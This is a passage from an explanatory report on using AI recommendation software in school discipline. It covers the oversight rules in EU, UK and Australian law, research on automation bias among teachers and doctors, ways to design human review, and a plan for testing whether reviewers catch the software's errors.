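A lawyer could make a better case for some recommendations. A tool that proposes moving a student to an alternative school might be "assigning" him to an institution. Permanent exclusion affects what education a student can get, although the third item is about judging the appropriate level rather than punishment. An ordinary two-day suspension doesn't fit any of the four items well. It is also unclear whether they cover an AI-writing detector that a teacher uses on homework, since homework isn't a test in the usual sense, but the detector's result may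 decide the mark.

Under Article 14, a system on the list must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers can stay aware of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. Article 26 requires the school to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

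Awareness may not achieve much, because the Greek teachers deferred to the algorithm's harsh marks despite their doubts about AI grading. A warning on the screen could satisfy part of the article without changing what the reviewer does.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses on this list.

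Since February 2025, EU law has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in schools or workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera marketed as detecting defiance from a student's face is illegal in an EU classroom. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to a program that infers anger from Owen's typed messages. A company selling cameras that detect aggression might try to rely on the safety exception.

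### Britain and Australia

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A head teacher who follows a risk score closely will therefore find it harder to show meaningful involvement than one who used the score as a reason to ask questions.

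Parliament didn't say what else makes involvement meaningful. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider factors beyond the software's data, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

The new law is also more permissive than the EU's. Organisations that don't use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, may generally make significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the person affected and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome. This matters less for suspensions in England, because education law gives the power to suspend to the head teacher. Government guidance also tells heads to take the pupil's views into account before deciding, unless that would be inappropriate.

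Australia relies on a national framework for generative AI in schools, which education ministers agreed in 2023. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes it as emphasising human responsibility for decisions that AI assists. Teachers and school leaders are supposed to keep control of those decisions, and people affected should have opportunities to question them. The framework is guidance, so a family can't sue a school for ignoring it, though other Australian laws on privacy, discrimination and suspension still apply. It covers only generative tools, which excludes counting rules and most risk scores.

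### Time, knowledge and authority

These rules differ most in what they demand of the reviewer herself.

| Rule | Status | Time | Knowledge | Authority to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goss v. Lopez* | Binding on US public schools | Hear the student before removal, or soon after in an emergency | The student's side, if he denies the charge | Implied: the student must have a chance to persuade |
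| US disability review | Binding | Within ten school days of the decision | File, teachers' observations, parents' information | The team's finding can return the student to school |
| Oklahoma's Act | Binding | Review before use, with no minimum | Undefined | "Final decision-making authority" |
| GDPR Article 22 | Binding | Undefined | Undefined; guidelines add all relevant data | Undefined; guidelines add authority and competence |
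| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027, for listed uses | Undefined | The system's limits; competence and training | Able to disregard or reverse output |
| UK automated-decision rules | Binding | Undefined | Undefined; guidance adds factors beyond the data | Undefined; guidance adds authority and competence |
| Australia's framework | Guidance | Undefined | Undefined | Staff keep control of decisions |

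The laws written for software mostly guarantee that a person can refuse its recommendations. They don't require that person to learn anything about the student that the software didn't have. The two older American rules do, because they involve the student or the parents.

In Oklahoma, the assistant principal with nine referrals to close before the buses leave could read and accept nine AI recommendations in nine minutes, and claim to have exercised the final authority that the new Act gives her. But if any of the nine is a suspension, *Goss* requires her to talk to the student.

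## Designing the human review and measuring whether it works

An assistant principal may already have read the software's recommendation of a three-day suspension when she starts the conversation that *Goss* requires. A school can change this by deciding who reviews a recommendation, what the reviewer sees and when, and what she has to write down. It can then measure whether the arrangement works. But it should first decide whether it wants the software to make recommendations at all.

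### Whether to use the software

Common Sense Media advises teachers not to generate behaviour intervention plans with AI. A good plan combines information gathered from several sources over a long time, while an AI assistant works from limited information. The organization tells teachers who use AI anyway to apply extra scrutiny. But to scrutinise a plan properly, someone would have to find out what the student's teachers have noticed and what is happening at home, which is most of the work of writing one.

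For other uses, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) suggests asking how much discretion the decision needs and how much trust the software deserves. That trust depends on how rigorously the software has been tested, how open its workings are, and how much harm a mistake would do.

| | Trustworthy software | Untrustworthy software |
|---|---|---|
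| Decision needs little discretion | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |
| Decision needs much discretion | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |

A school can let software send detention reminders automatically but bar it from assigning or even proposing suspensions. Sending a reminder requires no discretion, and a mistaken one wastes a minute of a student's time, whereas it takes a great deal of discretion to decide whether a student was defiant and whether to send them home for it.

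If the school does want recommendations, it needs a reviewer. Her teaching experience probably matters less than whether she can talk to the student, change the outcome and take her time. Common Sense Media says AI assistants require experienced educators because new teachers may lack the skills to evaluate the output. That is sensible for lesson plans, but years of teaching made no significant difference to how the Greek teachers treated the algorithm's marks. Unless a student is dangerous, a suspension can usually wait until the morning, when the reviewer has more time to consider it.

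### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A school can have the reviewer decide before she sees the software's recommendation, so that it can't influence her first judgement. The assistant principal reads the referral about Owen's swearing, talks to him and enters "one day". The screen then shows her that the software recommends three.

Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such features reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such features failed to reduce bias, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Judging whether Owen's message was a real threat is a fairly similar task.

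In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues varied when 59 trainee teachers saw an AI's predictions. Each trainee predicted the final grades of 25 students from eight facts about each student, such as absences, earlier grades and parents' education. One group saw the AI's prediction first. The other group made their own prediction, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

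| Average error | Trainee and AI agreed | Trainee and AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's prediction first | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Judged first | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Whether trainees judged before or after seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference. When the trainee and the AI disagreed, the averages favour judging first, but that could be chance. Trainees who judged first were less confident in their answers, which may not be a problem, because higher confidence was associated with larger errors in the researchers' statistical model. Wang and colleagues also suggest that when people and AI often disagree, judging first can make decisions worse by lowering confidence and then trust. That claim rests on a chain of estimates, and the plain averages in the table point the other way.

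The study provides little evidence about catching the AI's mistakes, because it didn't separate the AI's good predictions from its bad ones. The trainees also had every fact on the screen and didn't have to justify their decisions to a parent.

Even if judging first doesn't improve decisions, it leaves a useful record. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a common experimental method in which people make a prediction, receive advice and then decide again, so that researchers can compare the two answers. A school could do the same with its own cases:

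influence of the software = (final decision − first judgement) ÷ (recommendation − first judgement)

Suppose the assistant principal enters a punishment of one day, reads a recommendation of three days and settles on two. The software's influence is (2 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1), or 0.5. If the log left out her first judgement, anyone reading it would see that she cut the software's punishment by a day but not that the software had led her to double her own.

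This design adds a minute or two to each case. A reviewer in a hurry can also bypass it by typing any number to make the recommendation appear, so the school should check whether her first judgements vary with the facts.

### Showing evidence without a proposed consequence

A school can also switch off the recommended consequence and keep the features that gather evidence. The assistant principal would see the students' statements, the points where they disagree and the relevant row of the discipline matrix, and then decide for herself.

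The best evidence for this approach comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays. They saw either the image alone or the image with an AI's estimate of how likely a disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

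The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists' view. Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' own on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them and they moved towards its answers. The advice helped when the AI was confident a disease was absent, but made decisions worse when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at. An assistant principal would make the second mistake if she took the software's recommendation about Maya as confirmation of the lunch supervisor's report.

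The researchers conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, either a person or the AI should decide most cases alone, and few should go to a person with AI advice. A school that followed this would let software handle reminders and have administrators decide suspensions without seeing an AI recommendation.

The comparison with schools is loose. The radiologists received the clinical history on their screens, while an assistant principal has to find out about a hearing aid. The history also helped the radiologists only a little. But the radiology AI was trained on more than 200,000 images, and researchers had tested it against specialists. A school probably loses much less by hiding a disciplinary recommendation than a hospital does by hiding a good diagnosis.

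The choice of which evidence to show a reviewer can also influence their decision. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and others to weigh risk more heavily relative to other factors. The school could therefore hide a student's past entries until the administrator has decided what happened this time.

The main cost is that the administrator has to apply the matrix herself, and different administrators may apply it differently.

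### Training

Schools often respond to worries about software by promising to train staff. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure automation bias among doctors in Pakistan who used ChatGPT. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what AI can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors got correct suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

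Doctors given correct suggestions scored 85 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors in three cases scored 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, doctors did about 28 points worse on them.

This trial shows that a certificate from a 20-hour course doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors. It can't show whether the training worked, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, or no worse. No group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may also come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

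Agarwal and colleagues explained their AI to the radiologists, showed them 50 examples of its output and tested their understanding, but the radiologists still did poorly at combining its estimates with their own. Green cites earlier research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system.

Training that includes practice on wrong recommendations, with feedback on which ones the reviewer missed, may work better than lectures. It also produces the data a school needs to measure its review. But training 20 administrators for 20 hours each takes 400 hours, which they could otherwise spend talking to students.

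### Explanations and warnings

In the earlier experiment, written reasons made tutors more likely to accept an AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. *AI Watchdog*, however, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

Suppose the software explains a recommendation for Owen by listing his two entries for swearing, with their dates, and the row of the matrix it applied. The assistant principal can check all of this in a minute, and might notice that one entry was about a dropped lunch tray. If the software instead writes that Owen shows "an escalating pattern of hostility towards staff", she has nothing to check, and he sounds worse. A school should ask for explanations that list their sources, although she wouldn't learn about the hospital from either kind.

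Warnings about particular cases have better evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with suggestions from a newer version of ChatGPT. The suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other AI models had rated the suggestion. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The true benefit could plausibly be between about 1 and 14 points, and the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the overall accuracy figure.

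A disciplinary version might show a red light when a recommendation exceeds what the matrix allows, which would be useful and easy to build. But a light based on other AI models' assessments would probably turn green for Maya's suspension, because those models would all be given the lunch supervisor's report. A green light in a case like hers could be worse than no light if it persuades the administrator that someone has already checked.

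### Written reasons, second reviewers and appeals

Some public agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists both practices among those that researchers still need to evaluate, so a school that adopts them is relying on common sense rather than evidence from trials.

Requiring reasons only for overrides is a bad idea because it makes accepting the recommendation the easier option for a tired reviewer. A better form requires every reviewer to record one fact they learned from a person rather than from the software. An entry such as "Maya says Jordan pulled out her hearing aid, and another student saw it" is hard to write without having talked to anyone. A box for general reasons invites stock phrases, which an AI assistant can easily generate.

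A second reviewer helps most if they form their own view before seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, since either may sway them. A second review also takes up another administrator's time, so a school would probably reserve it for suspensions. At Kenwood, three people reviewed the alert correctly, but it did no good because their conclusion didn't reach the principal in time. A school therefore has to delay the punishment until both reviewers have finished.

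An appeal brings in the person most likely to know the missing fact. But, as Green points out about automated decisions generally, people must ask for an appeal after the harm has begun, and many don't know how to or can't. Owen's mother is in hospital, so nobody at home is likely to write to the school. He will also have served a one-day suspension before anyone reads a letter.

A school could give students most of the benefit of an appeal before they are punished. It could ask every student who gets an automatic detention whether there is anything the school should know, and wait a day before the detention takes effect. For a suspension, someone who hasn't seen the recommendation could hear the appeal that afternoon. Some students will invent excuses, and staff will need time to check them.

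### Green's case against relying on human oversight

None of these designs comes close to guaranteeing that a reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. Green argues that governments rely on such reviewers anyway. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers about government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

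He argues that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. People often override software when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Judges in several parts of the United States, for instance, have frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Reviewing the software's answer can also be harder than doing the original job, since the reviewer often doesn't know how the software reached it.

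Green also objects that a promise of human review makes a flawed tool look safe. A vendor can advertise software as fairer than people and answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks it. Minga similarly advertises that automation avoids bias but leaves schools responsible for the rules they set.

He also finds a contradiction in policies that allow software as long as it doesn't determine the result. A school has no reason to pay for recommendations that never change its decisions, and if they do change them, the school should know whether they improve them.

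Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he would require an agency to justify the tool in writing before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public or an elected body would also have to approve. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A school board could do the same for disciplinary software.

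Some of the evidence supports human review more than Green's argument suggests. He cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors, and he accepts that better design may bring some improvement. The traffic-light trial supports his point about design.

Schools also differ from many of the settings Green discusses. A judge looking at a risk score is trying to predict the future and may know little that would improve the prediction. The assistant principal who asks Maya what happened learns the fact that settles the case. Green could reply that people still give too much weight to whatever the software emphasises. He argues that if software leaves out something essential to a decision, the agency should add it or stop using the software.

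Vendors cannot add information about the hearing aid because nobody recorded it. Green's rule, if followed strictly, would stop software from proposing a suspension for a shove. The school would lose little, since an administrator can consult the discipline matrix herself.

A school board can also approve a tool as carelessly as an administrator can approve its recommendations, and a small district may have nobody who can run an experiment. But a board has months to consider one product and can refuse to vote until it sees test results.

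### The moral crumple zone

If the school suspends Maya and the hearing aid comes to light a week later, people will probably blame the assistant principal. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* why that can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it. Blaming the person nearest to the failure protects the system's reputation.

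Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

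The Kenwood principal was in a similar position when she called for help after missing a cancellation that her phone may have hidden. An assistant principal is also in this position if her district gives her half an hour to review nine recommendations on a confusing screen.

However, a school administrator usually has more control than a reactor operator in an emergency. She can close the laptop and go talk to the student. If she had time to do that and didn't, the district shouldn't use the concept to excuse her. After a wrongful suspension, the district should ask what the reviewer could have known and done in the time she had, and who decided how much time that was. It should also ask the vendor and the person who bought the software to answer for their part.

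### Why the override rate proves little

A district will probably report how often its reviewers override the software to show that they aren't simply clicking "accept", but this rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer overturns 40 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. Her override rate is 8.5 per cent, but she missed 60 errors, and 45 of her 85 overrides were mistakes.

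The reviewer leaves 60 wrong recommendations in place and adds 45 mistakes of her own, for a total of 105 errors. Without review, there would have been 100.

She does better than chance. Someone who overrode 8.5 per cent of the recommendations at random would catch 8.5 wrong ones and overturn 76.5 right ones, leaving 168 errors. She is eight times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but there are nine times as many right ones, so she still overrides more right recommendations than wrong ones.

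With the same 85 overrides, the number of errors depends entirely on how many of them were justified:

errors = 185 − 2 × (wrong recommendations caught)

Eighty-five overrides would leave 15 errors if all were right and 185 if all were wrong, but the override rate would be 8.5 per cent either way. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. Even that threshold assumes that each justified override corrects the whole mistake, and the Greek teachers often corrected only part of it.

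A school therefore needs to know both how often the reviewer catches wrong recommendations (here, 40 per cent) and how often the reviewer overturns right ones (here, 5 per cent). *Engaging with AI* (2025) similarly measures how often people follow AI when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong.

The total still treats every error as equally bad. Suppose that all 100 wrong recommendations are suspensions that students didn't deserve, and that the 45 mistaken overrides let students off too lightly. Someone who thinks a wrongful suspension is three times as harmful as undeserved leniency would count the harm like this:

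| Arrangement | Wrongful suspensions | Undeserved leniency | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| One reviewer | 60 | 45 | 105 | 225 |
| Random overrides at the same rate | 91.5 | 76.5 | 168 | 351 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 36 | 88 | 124 | 196 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 84 | 2 | 86 | 254 |

The reviewer who increased the total number of errors now seems well worth having. She is better than no review whenever a wrongful suspension is weighted more than about 1.13 times as heavily as undeserved leniency.

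The best way to use a second reviewer also depends on whether the school counts all errors or only wrongful suspensions. Requiring both reviewers to agree before overturning a recommendation produces the fewest errors but leaves 84 students wrongly suspended. Letting either reviewer overturn it produces more errors overall but fewer wrongful suspensions. These figures assume the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, so the real benefit of a second reviewer would probably be smaller.

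Choosing the weights is a moral judgement, and undeserved leniency can harm other students. If Jordan is punished too lightly, Maya may lose her hearing aid again. The table would also look very different if the reviewer's 45 mistaken overrides had made punishments harsher, as some judges' overrides did. A district should record whether each override made the punishment harsher or more lenient.

### A test plan

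The number of wrong recommendations, assumed earlier, is hard to find out because disciplinary cases rarely have right and wrong answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on over-reliance has used multiple-choice questions, which do. Agarwal and colleagues faced a similar problem because many chest diseases have no definitive test, so they averaged five specialists' opinions. A district could ask three or five administrators from different schools to judge each test case separately and treat the majority view as correct.

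Testing should start before any reviewer relies on the software. For a term, the software produces recommendations that nobody at the school sees, while administrators decide cases as usual. The panel then judges a sample of the recommendations and of the administrators' decisions. If administrators get 90 cases in 1,000 wrong on their own and 105 wrong when they review the software's recommendations, using the software makes decisions less accurate, however careful the review.

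The district then plants errors in old cases from other districts, with the names changed. This is safer than altering recommendations about current students, since an administrator might announce a false punishment before anyone could stop her. If 20 administrators each review 50 of these cases, including 5 with a recommendation that the panel considers wrong, the district gets 100 planted errors and 900 sound recommendations, enough to estimate both of the figures it needs. At three minutes a case, each administrator spends two and a half hours on the review.

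A smaller test would be much less informative. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 per cent. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. Five errors per person are far too few to estimate an individual's catch rate, so the district shouldn't use the results to rank its staff. It should also keep planted errors rare. In the doctors' trials, half of the cases could contain one, and people who see that many mistakes may become more alert than they would be at work.

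The district could test whether a reviewing administrator would discover a missing fact by having a colleague play the student in a few cases, since reading old files can't show this. Even 20 such interviews would be worth doing. The colleague would know about a hearing aid or a parent in hospital, but would mention it only if the administrator asked what happened.

Once the software is in use, someone should re-review a sample of real decisions without seeing the recommendation or the outcome. The sample has to include recommendations that the reviewer accepted, because those contain the mistakes she missed. In the example above, the panel could judge all 85 overrides and 100 of the 915 accepted recommendations. If it found 7 of the 100 were wrong, the district would estimate about 64 wrong among all 915, though the true number could plausibly be between 30 and 125. For a few of these cases,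 a panel member should also talk to the student again.

The software can record the minutes spent on each case. A long review isn't necessarily a good one, but an administrator who closes a suspension in 40 seconds hasn't talked to anybody. The district should also check whether the software saves any time, since AI advice made doctors about 4 per cent slower in the radiology experiment.

The district can test whether reviewers treat students unequally by giving different administrators the same planted error under different students' names. With 50 errors for each group of names, this paired test can detect only large differences. If reviewers really caught 80 per cent of errors for one group and 60 per cent for the other, the test would show a gap of 20 points or more only about half the time. After taking legal advice about the federal letter of August 2026, the district can also compare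 actual suspensions and overrides by race and disability, as Green recommends for race.

Appeals can show what reviewers miss. For each successful appeal, the district should record which fact changed the outcome and whether the reviewer could have learned it by asking. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that reviews work, since students like Owen are unlikely to appeal.

Finally, the school board should decide in advance which results would end the use of recommendations. After the district has paid for the software and trained its staff, almost any result can seem good enough to continue. The right numbers depend on how much harm the board will accept, but for recommended suspensions they might look like this:

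| Measure | Withdraw the recommendations if |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch fewer than 80 of 100 |
| Blind re-review | Wrongful suspensions are more common than in the term without software |
| Time and records | Any suspension takes effect without a recorded conversation with the student, except in an emergency |
| Different names, same error | Catch rates differ by 20 points or more |
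| Appeals | Three in a term succeed because of a fact the reviewer could have learned by asking |

Someone other than the vendor or the official who chose the product should judge whether it has passed. If it fails, the school can keep the automatic reminders but should review every suspension that began as a recommendation, starting with those of students still at home.
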